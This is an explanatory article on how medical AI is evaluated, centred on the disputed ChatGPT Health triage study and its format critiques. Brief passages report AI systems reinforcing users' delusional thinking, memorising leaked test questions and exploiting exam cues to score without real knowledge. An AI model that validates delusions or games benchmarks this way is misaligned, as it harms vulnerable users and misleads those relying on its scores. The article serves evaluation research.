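# Reusable methods for evaluating medical AI

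## What a medical AI evaluation measures, and why its results go out of date

Medical AI evaluation tests how well artificial intelligence performs medical tasks, such as answering health questions, proposing a diagnosis or judging how urgently a patient needs care. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write replies to a written request, called a prompt. Researchers usually test these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and report the share a model gets right.

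The most widely used medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Deborah Raji, a co-author of that paper, says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that researchers use exams because they are the easiest medical tests to get hold of. Exams have also become too easy for current models. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 94.3% on MedQA and Gemini 3 Pro at 95.1%, which leaves little room to distinguish between good models.

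### The model, the product and the person

A score applies to the system that produced the answers. Researchers often test a bare model through an API, which lets one program send text to another and receive the reply. The public uses the model through a product such as the ChatGPT website, where the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees), safety filters, memory of earlier chats and sometimes a router that selects which model will answer. If the product also searches the web, its mistakes may come from the pages it finds. When a patient uses the product, the outcome also depends on what the patient thinks to mention and does with the advice.

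*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared models accessed through an API with the corresponding chatbot products. The researchers sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, using nine general benchmarks, none of them medical. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The systems' rankings also differed, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the API and chat rankings on each benchmark, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests hardly narrowed the accuracy gap. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. This uncertainty matters for explaining the gap, but much less to a clinic choosing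 a product based on its API score.

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the gap between API and website results, because its size and direction can differ between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the website version showed more harmful behaviour.

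A drawback of testing the product itself is that testers may not be able to see how it is set up. A March 2026 audit of seven web chatbots, *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, reports that its testers could not fully observe the exact model behind each website, the routing, the sampling settings or the hidden safety policies.

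### One case, from vignette to score

An invented patient, a 34-year-old woman, has had a swollen, tender left calf for two days. She took a long flight last week and uses a combined contraceptive pill. She has no chest pain and is not breathless. A short written case like this is called a vignette, and the task here is triage, deciding how urgently she needs care: (A) emergency department now, (B) a clinician within 24 hours, (C) a routine appointment, or (D) care at home. Several steps lie between this text and the final score, and each can change the score even if the system's medical ability stays the same.

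The vignette's clinical content is its medical facts: the calf, the flight, the pill and the absence of breathlessness. Its presentation is everything that can change while those facts stay the same, including wording, order, length, tone and apparent source. A tester could write the case as a terse hospital note or as a worried message without capitals. A physician should treat both as equally urgent, but a model might not.

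Results also depend on the prompt. A system told to "Reply with one letter" can't add a condition or ask a question back, as it could if asked "What should I do?" Answer format is the variable at issue in the triage test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. Format matters even among multiple-choice tests. Alaa and colleagues found that every model's accuracy on MedQA fell as they added answer options. Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2024) ran all their models under the same settings in *MEDIC*, a suite of clinical tests, and warn that the scores may therefore differ from the developers' own figures.

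Suppose the system answers, "This could be a clot in a deep vein. Get seen today. If you become breathless, call an ambulance." If asked again, it may answer differently, because language models generate words partly at random. Most of these differences don't affect the meaning, but *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes how one word partway through an answer can change the meaning of the rest.

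Someone must now match the answer to a letter. A careful reader would record B, but an AI grader, a second language model used for this step, might record A because the answer mentions an ambulance. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 of their automatic readings by hand and agreed with 98.7%, though most of their benchmarks asked for a letter or a number, which is much easier to extract than advice. The tester might instead use a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. If a rubric gives two points for naming a possible clot, two for same-day care and one for the warning about breathlessness, a longer answer has more chances to earn them.

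The reference label is the answer the test's authors count as correct, usually after asking a panel of physicians. Say the panel chose B. Another panel, thinking of a town where only the emergency department can scan a leg at the weekend, might choose A. The system's answer would then become under-triage, advice less urgent than the label, without a word of it changing. (Over-triage is the opposite error.)

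Finally, the scoring rule determines whether a neighbouring level earns half a point or none, and whether a refusal counts as an error or is left out of the total. In Alaa and colleagues' comparison with hospital records, GPT-4 often gave no answer, so its low score is hard to interpret.

### Validity, reliability and agreement

A test has validity to the extent that its score measures what the tester claims it measures. MedQA supposedly measures medical knowledge that a model could use in practice, and Alaa and colleagues checked this against the records of a large academic medical centre. They matched each exam question to ten physicians' notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the plan for a real patient. They then asked how often a model handled the real case correctly, given that it had answered the matching exam question correctly:

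α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question)

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be 1. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the real cases, with an α of 0.29, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get the real case right. Llama 3 scored 54% on MedQA and 48% on the real cases, with an α of 0.56. Across the seven models in the paper's table, the correlation between exam and real-case accuracy works out at about −0.06, which is weaker than the "modest" correlation the paper describes. Seven models is a small sample, the models are now old, and two cases that share a diagnosis may not be equally hard. Any hospital could still repeat the check on current models.

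Reliability is a separate measure of whether a repeated run would give the same score. Wang and colleagues ran every question five times and computed the chance that two runs would both be right or both be wrong. It was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface, so about one in nineteen pairs of chat runs disagreed. This measures only consistency, so a system that sent our patient home every time would have perfect reliability.

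Graders also have to agree with each other, and the raw percentage of agreement overstates their reliability. Suppose two physicians each label the same 100 answers safe or unsafe.

| | Physician 2: safe | Physician 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1: safe | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Physician 1: unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. But both say "safe" most of the time, and two people who did that without reading anything would agree often too. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

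κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both physicians would say "safe" with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 and both "unsafe" with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so pₑ = 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The physicians agreed poorly on the unsafe answers, which matter most. Of the 20 answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 5. Had each called about half the answers unsafe, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70, so readers need the table of ratings to interpret kappa. For ordered categories such as triage levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts confusing A with B as a smaller disagreement than confusing A with D.

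### Why scores expire

The most obvious reason results go out of date is that companies replace their models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records of medical papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. In early 2023, studies were published an average of about four months after the release of the newest model they named. By mid-2026, the average was about eighteen months. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from medicine and other fields. Among the 2026 publications for which a successor model could be identified, 97% came out after the successor was released.

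Slow publication explains only part of the delay. Gabashvili found that, of the journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, 80.6% were already behind when the journal received the manuscript. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point to the choice of model. In their map, 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development lagged no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. An old model does not make a finding false, and a newer model may do no better on the same task, but readers cannot assume that the result still applies.

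Products also change without notice, which *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls service drift. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with an August run of the same prompts through the same API address. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports a milder medical example, comparing three chatbots' answers to 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, and not always for the better. Some of those changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, and only repeats on the same day would show how much.

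Drift also undermines pooled results. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected to a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care because its combined figure for "GPT-4" covered several versions and so described no system that a clinician could use. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the meta-analysis, accepted in *Authors’ Reply* that one label may cover different versions. They added that health researchers seldom pool identical treatments anyway, and that their appendix recorded versions and test dates. Their reply is fair, but it helps only where the original studies reported the version, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half of the randomised trials that named a model did not report its version.

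Finally, published questions leak into training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy a new benchmark into repositories, forums and derived datasets, and developers then collect those pages as training text. Deleting the original questions is not enough, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), because paraphrases and worked solutions can still point to the answer.

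*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that models memorize test questions. The study let four base models (models that have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots) keep writing after they had answered a test question, and counted the other questions from the same test that they then reproduced exactly, answers included. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last. This penalty is harsh because the model might have solved some of those questions unaided, but the count also misses anything it learned in paraphrase. None of the 20 was a dedicated medical benchmark, but medical questions can be copied in the same way, and MedQA has been public since 2020.

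### Findings and procedures

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes dated observations from general claims. "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, but "large language models achieve 68%" describes a changing set of models and may be false by the time it is published. The paper proposes that accuracy figures and rankings go out of date fastest, while findings about people, such as whether patients trust the advice, often last longer. This proposal is based on 40 hand-picked papers, only three of which clearly reran their evaluation on a successor model, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts how long findings last.

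An evaluation method can stay useful after its results go out of date, because other people can apply it to newer systems. Reusing a method requires a fuller record than most studies keep. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a framework for testing AI dietary advice, calls for recording the model and version, the access dates, the system instructions, the complete prompts, the sampling settings and the sources of any retrieved text. The test questions also need protection, and some testers regenerate them over time.

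In the procedures most worth rerunning, the tester holds one thing fixed, changes another and compares the results. A matched comparison runs the same cases under two conditions that differ in one respect. Suppose a system triages 200 vignettes twice, answering once in free text and once with a single letter, and gets 170 and 150 right. Because the cases are the same, hard cases and doubtful reference labels affect both scores. If 28 cases were right only in free text and 8 only with a letter, the difference of 20 comes entirely from those 36 cases. Running one condition twice, unchanged, shows how many cases change between right and wrong by chance.

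Such a comparison can still mislead if more than one thing changed. A grader has to interpret free text but not a letter answer, so some of the 20 cases may reflect the grader's habits rather than the system's advice. A tester can check this by having physicians read the 36 flipped answers without knowing the grader's decisions. Other matched comparisons swap a real disease for an invented one, or move a false claim from a social media post into a hospital letter. The size of the difference will go out of date with the model that produced it, but testers can reuse the paired cases unchanged on the next model.

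## Same patients, different answer formats: the ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Within three weeks of publication, a group in Sydney argued that the answer format caused this result, because the product had to choose one of four letters. The group later reran the original cases in four formats. The results partly contradicted its first argument, and it withdrew the stronger version of its claim.

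### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

Ramaswamy and colleagues started with 30 patient cases from 21 fields of medicine. Each case had one version with only the symptoms and history, and another that added objective data such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Three physicians independently used published guidelines to assign each of the resulting 60 vignettes to a level of urgency: (A) monitor at home, (B) see a doctor in the next few weeks, (C) see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or (D) go to the emergency department now. (These letters run in the opposite order from those in the swollen-calf example.) The physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. They settled on one correct level for half of the vignettes (the clear cases) and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest (the edge cases).

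The researchers then varied four details other than the clinical facts. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. In some versions, family or friends had played down the symptoms, and in some, the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Using every combination of these details gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 prompts in total. Team members entered each prompt once, in a new conversation on the ChatGPT website, between January 9 and 11.

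All the prompts followed one template. It was written in the first person but organised like a hospital form, with labelled fields for symptoms and history. The longer version also had fields for vital signs and laboratory values. ChatGPT Health was instructed to use only the information in the message and to reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

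On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It chose the right level for 93% of the patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right for only 48% of the emergencies and 35% of the patients who could stay at home. Most of the errors with patients who could stay at home came from the vignettes without objective data, where it unnecessarily sent 95% of them to a doctor.

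Of the four varied details, only the minimising remark had a statistically detectable effect, and only on edge cases. The recommendation differed from the answer to the plain version of the vignette 8 times out of 240 (3.3%) without the remark and 32 times out of 240 (13.3%) with it. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw odds ratio from those counts is only about 4.5. The reported figure is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a single vignette, and that estimate exceeds the raw one when some vignettes change answer much more easily than others.

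The remark seems to have reduced the answers' stability more than their caution. Of the 40 shifts, 21 went toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the lowest level that the physicians accepted. The effect of race was not statistically significant, but Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that the confidence interval, from 0.51 to 7.53, still allowed for substantial under-triage of Black patients.

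### Four vignettes behind the headline

Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as their sole correct answer. They described two patients, each with and without objective data. One had an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each of the four vignettes had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses. The 51.6% is the 33 of those responses that recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

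The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the under-triaged responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 13 of 16 responses with objective data and 15 of 16 without. It under-triaged DKA in 5 of 16 responses with objective data and 0 of 16 without.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, a co-author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the product recognised textbook emergencies but misjudged cases in which time played a part. That may be right, but the evidence of misjudgement comes from two medical conditions, and the second batch ran on January 27, possibly on a different build of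 the product. Pooling the two batches gives 33 under-triaged responses out of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor the first batch's 51.6% is a general rate for emergencies, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

ChatGPT under-triaged 9% of all the clear cases and over-triaged 25%, but Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told British GPs that it had under-triaged more than half the cases it was given.

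Sixty-four responses may still look like a fair-sized sample. But the 16 answers to one vignette respond to nearly the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers to the same vignette are no more alike than answers to different vignettes, and 1 if all the answers to a vignette are the same. With m responses per vignette, the loss of information is

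design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Assume that ρ is 0.8. With m = 16, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, and 64 / 13 is about 5. The 0.8 is an assumption for illustration, but the published counts suggest something not far off. A standard estimate from 13, 15, 5 and 0 out of 16 comes to about 0.62, which would leave six effective observations. (Four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ with any precision.)

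If the 64 responses were independent, a rough 95% interval around the headline figure would run from 39% to 64%. With five effective observations, the same formula gives 7% to 96%. Adding variants would hardly help, because with ρ at 0.8, even a thousand versions of each of these four vignettes would provide only about five effective observations. Testing 64 different emergencies once each would provide 64.

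Ramaswamy and colleagues were aware of the problem, describing the responses to a vignette as "clustered and non-independent" and allowing for this in their tests of the four details. A reviewer said more bluntly that if the variations barely affected the output, the researchers had not really stress-tested the product 960 times. The problem affects the finding about the minimising remark less, because that finding comes from comparing answers with and without the remark across the same 30 vignettes.

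### Objections to the prompt

The reviewers also objected to the prompts. One wrote that real patients would not write like this, and suggested letting the product answer freely and then matching its advice to the four levels. The same reviewer suspected the product might hedge more if it weren't forced to choose a level. Another pointed out that nobody had checked the vignettes against the way consumers describe their symptoms.

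OpenAI made a similar complaint. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer is a weaker reply because, as Ramaswamy and colleagues noted, OpenAI's own HealthBench tests include emergency referrals, and people will ask about emergencies regardless of the terms of use.

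The researchers defended the template by saying that they needed identical wording to isolate the effect of race, gender and the other details, and that a letter gave them an outcome they could record without interpreting it. They also argued that tidy vignettes probably made the task easier, so 51.6% was likely a lower bound on the errors real users would encounter. This second argument is weaker because, although a real patient may leave out the important symptom, the product can ask about it, which the template prevented. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tried any alternative wording, and they added the forced letter to the paper's limitations.

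### Study 1: the asthma case with and without a letter

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the format objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they used five models through the API: GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models. Their first study used 17 new cases, which language models drafted under a physician's direction. In one condition, the models received the original study's instructions, including the requirement to answer with a letter. In the other, they received a lay message with no instructions, and two AI graders matched each free-text answer to a level of urgency. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them.

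The researchers ran a single asthma case 25 times per model with the answer restricted to a letter and 25 times in free text, keeping the clinical content fixed. When restricted to a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended emergency care in every run in both formats.

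The effect is clear for the asthma case. But 25 runs of one vignette are even more clustered than 16 variants of four vignettes, so the tiny p-values apply only to this patient, described in this way. The description matters a lot, because when the study presented the same case as a brief lay message, all five models chose emergency care in every run, even with the full exam-style instructions and a forced letter answer.

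However, results got worse when the researchers removed the exam-style instructions from the original prompt for the DKA patient without objective data. Four of the five models had chosen emergency care with the instructions, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in both repeats without them. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that removing the instructions helped some models and hurt others, but its abstract still called the forced letter "the dominant failure mechanism".

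### Study 2: the original vignettes in four formats

The revised paper, from October 2026, adds a second and better-controlled study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 vignettes, in the version without a remark or an obstacle. They also rewrote each vignette as a message that a patient might type, keeping every fact. A physician checked all 60 rewrites and judged that eight had changed the apparent urgency, and the researchers replaced eight rewrites. The models answered each wording in both formats, as a letter and as free text.

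| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Answering with a letter instead of free text made little difference to overall accuracy on the original wording, but it raised the models' scores by 5.7 points on the patient-style messages. On the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate for patient-style messages with free-text answers was 50%, close to the original headline figure. This format was the most natural of the four, and critics of the forced letter would have expected it to do best.

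For each vignette, this table counts the responses that sent the patient to the emergency department, which shows where the misses occurred. The ChatGPT Health column covers all 16 variants, while each of the six models answered only the plain version, twice.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style, letter | Six models, patient-style, free text |
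|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with data | 3/16 | 12/12 | 12/12 | 7/12 or 8/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1/16 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 0/12 |
| DKA, with data | 11/16 | 12/12 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16/16 | 12/12 | 12/12 | 3/12 or 6/12 |

Where the last column gives two figures, the two AI graders scored the same answers differently. They disagreed more over the DKA patient without data when the models answered the original wording in free text. One grader counted one emergency recommendation among the six answers, and the other counted five.

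The graders placed every under-triaged free-text answer at C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and none of these answers told an emergency patient to stay at home or wait weeks. For the DKA patient without data, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they scored "see someone today" as C. When the models answered with a letter instead, they gave D for the same patient message in all 12 runs.

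The models usually gave such conditional advice. A keyword search of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages found that 60% made more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. The conditional share was also 60% when the models answered the original wording in free text, so the patient-style language did not cause it. A four-letter scale cannot record advice such as "go now if your ketones are high". Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that even their free-text condition scores the opening of a conversation as final advice, and they call for tests that continue the conversation with scripted answers.

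A physician also audited 24 of the free-text answers, mostly hard ones, and rated the advice as safe in 20 of 23 answers. In a second look at 15 contested answers, the physician always read the recommendation the same way as at least one AI grader. The physician disagreed more with the benchmark's reference labels. The physician's own choice fell within the range that the original study accepted in fewer than half of the contested cases, and the physician did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

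If that view is right, 28 of the original 33 misses are disputable. But one physician's opinion on a deliberately difficult sample is not enough to overturn the judgment of three physicians who worked from guidelines and agreed closely. In the version with objective data, the asthma patient had low oxygen, a peak flow far below normal and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as signs of approaching respiratory failure. The version without those data keeps D as the only correct answer, which is harder to defend.

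### Why the two studies disagree

Study 1 removed the instructions and the forced letter together, so it could not show which of them mattered. It also used different cases from Study 2. The models plainly recommended emergency care for Study 1's asthma patient when they answered in free text, but three of them chose a lower level when they had to answer with a letter. In Study 2, the models gave a conditional plan for the DKA patient without data. The graders placed that plan at C, but the models chose D when they had to pick a letter. A letter removes the conditions from a recommendation, and whether that raises or lowers the score depends on the case, the model and the grader.

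In the current version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage "is not supported in general form". They also narrowed the title and conclusions. They still claim that the measured accuracy of these models depends on the answer format, but they no longer claim that the format, rather than the models' ability, causes the failures.

Even the narrower claim needs some care, because the models produced a new answer in each condition. The authors acknowledge this in their limitations section, although they write elsewhere that identical advice scores differently when it arrives as a letter. A model that has to choose a letter may recommend something different from what it would have written freely, so the difference between formats mixes a change in the advice with a change in how the graders record it. The letter conditions also differ from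 each other, because the original prompt asked for an explanation and the patient-style version forbade one.

Physicians could use the original data to separate the two effects. Each of the 960 replies contains a written explanation as well as a letter. Physicians could read each explanation with the letter hidden, assign a level of urgency, and compare it with ChatGPT Health's letter from the same reply. A large gap would suggest that the errors came from the choice of letter, while a small gap would suggest that they came from the advice itself.

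Reading letters automatically can also introduce errors. In an extra experiment, the researchers put a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician before the patient-style messages. Their first extraction program mishandled text formatting and reported over-triage that had not happened. After they corrected it, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the paper, though this was a single run.

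### How much of the failure belongs to ChatGPT Health

The best evidence for the original finding comes from its critics' first study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 all 16 original prompts for the asthma patient without objective data, which forced it to answer with a letter. It chose the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health had done so once. Both received the same prompts, so the answer format alone cannot explain ChatGPT Health's result. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplement that ChatGPT Health appeared to run on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may account for much of the difference. Testing frontier models through an API could not have revealed that the public was getting weaker advice.

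The explanations also suggest that the advice itself was unsound, not just the letter. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient that speaking in full sentences was reassuring and that the attack did not appear immediately life-threatening. It identified "early or mild" DKA but advised medical assessment "soon", although the guidelines treat DKA as an emergency.

Another of the original findings concerns a banner that ChatGPT Health can display, with a link to a suicide crisis line. The researchers only recorded whether the banner was on the screen, so the finding doesn't depend on the letter or on a grader's interpretation of the advice. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none. They extended the test to seven such patients, each with and without objective data, and the banner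 appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It was missing from most of the vignettes in which the patient had named a method.

Later models also under-triage some respiratory patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. These rates are well below 51.6%, but the cases and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison.

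### The format effect inside open models

Researchers can inspect the numbers inside an open model as it runs. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to look for the point at which the answer format takes effect. They ran the same 60 patient-style cases with and without an added block of text asking the model to answer with a letter. Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points more accurate in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text, and Qwen3-8B was 6.7 points less accurate, although the Qwen difference could easily be chance.

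Much of the small Gemma model's difficulty with lettered answers came from the order of the options. In the original order, it often chose B when the correct answer was C. When the researchers reran every case with the four options in each of the 23 other orders, its accuracy with a letter rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text. Its choices mostly followed the content of the options as they moved, so it was not simply favoring one letter. Any tester who uses lettered options can reorder them with little effort.

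Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was reading the case, the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time, whichever answer format followed. Just before the answer began, it ranked them less reliably, and for Qwen it did no better than chance. With a letter prompt, the activity at that moment reflected mostly the multiple-choice instructions and very little of the medical content. The authors infer that the format affects the model when it selects its answer, not when it reads the case.

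That is plausible, but part of it follows from the study's design. These models process text from left to right, and the request for a letter came after the case, so the request could not have affected how they processed the case. The urgency signal also weakened before free-text answers, so the weakening alone cannot explain a difference between formats. When the researchers altered the internal features most closely linked to the format, at most 2 of the 60 letter answers changed. They describe their results as correlations and plan a more direct causal test.

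### Changing how the patient writes

A tester can also keep the answer format fixed and vary the patient's message. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes to 61 cancer cases with patient questions, generated by GPT-4, and to 147 health questions from Reddit. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic), added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lower or upper case. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the messages, and an AI grader recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

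The researchers ran every message three times, used the original messages to measure how often the advice changed by chance, and counted only the changes beyond that level. Colourful language had the largest effect, changing the advice about managing at home in an extra 12.9% of cases. The figure was 9.8% for uncertain language, 7.0% for typing errors, 6.4% for extra spaces and 6.0% for lower case. The changes tended to reduce care. On average, they raised the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home by about four percentage points, and most of them affected women more than men on the question of whether to see a clinician. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so these effects can't be detected from the total score alone.

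Some of the nine changes give more reliable results than others. A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages for tone and gender, graded all the answers, and was also one of the four models under test. The colourful versions were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, and their dramatic wording may carry clinical information, since a patient who calls a pain unbearable might be in more pain. Simple text rules made the changes to typing, spaces and capital letters without altering the medical facts, so those results are easier to trust.

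Clinicians' responses can help settle whether a change of tone should affect a model's advice. If clinicians also change their advice when a message becomes more dramatic, a model that does the same may be responding to something clinically relevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to altered versions of the same cases, and reports that changes of gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'.

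## Exam questions altered to expose guessing

In a multiple-choice exam, the correct answer is always among the options, so a test-taker can score points without working out the case. Suppose a student knows a share k of the answers and guesses among m options on the other questions. The expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

A student who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 70% on average. If the student can rule out two implausible options each time and guesses between the other two, the average rises to 80%. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* describes how students who know none of the content can narrow their guesses in this way.

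The question may also have been in a language model's training data, or the model may have learned a shortcut, a cue that tends to accompany the right answer but doesn't make it right. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) mentions image software that identified melanoma, a skin cancer, by the ruler in the photograph.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) that shows a photograph and asks, "What is the diagnosis?" The options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis (an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle), endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Five models correctly chose dermatomyositis, and three of them still chose it when the researchers withheld the photograph.

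### Questions about an imaginary organ

Griot and colleagues wanted questions whose answers no model could have learned. A physician wrote a short description of the Glianorex, an imaginary organ with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 264 by GPT-4 Turbo and 224 by Claude. The two models also translated the questions into French. Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks.

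Pure guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 63.8%, while two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions.

The researchers then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it was given the whole question, so the options alone accounted for about half of its margin over chance. It did not favour longer options, but its written reasoning included the rule that highly specific answers are often correct in exams.

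Some of the remaining margin probably came from ordinary inference. One sample question describes a night-shift worker with an imaginary disease who takes no exercise, eats processed food and drinks heavily. The correct option includes an exercise plan, a dietary supplement, giving up alcohol and a strategy for the body clock, while two of the others involve surgery or a transplant. A careful reader could choose correctly without having heard of the Glianorex. The physicians' scores are therefore surprisingly low, but they are a weak human baseline because there were only two physicians and both reported that the invented terms had led them to guess.

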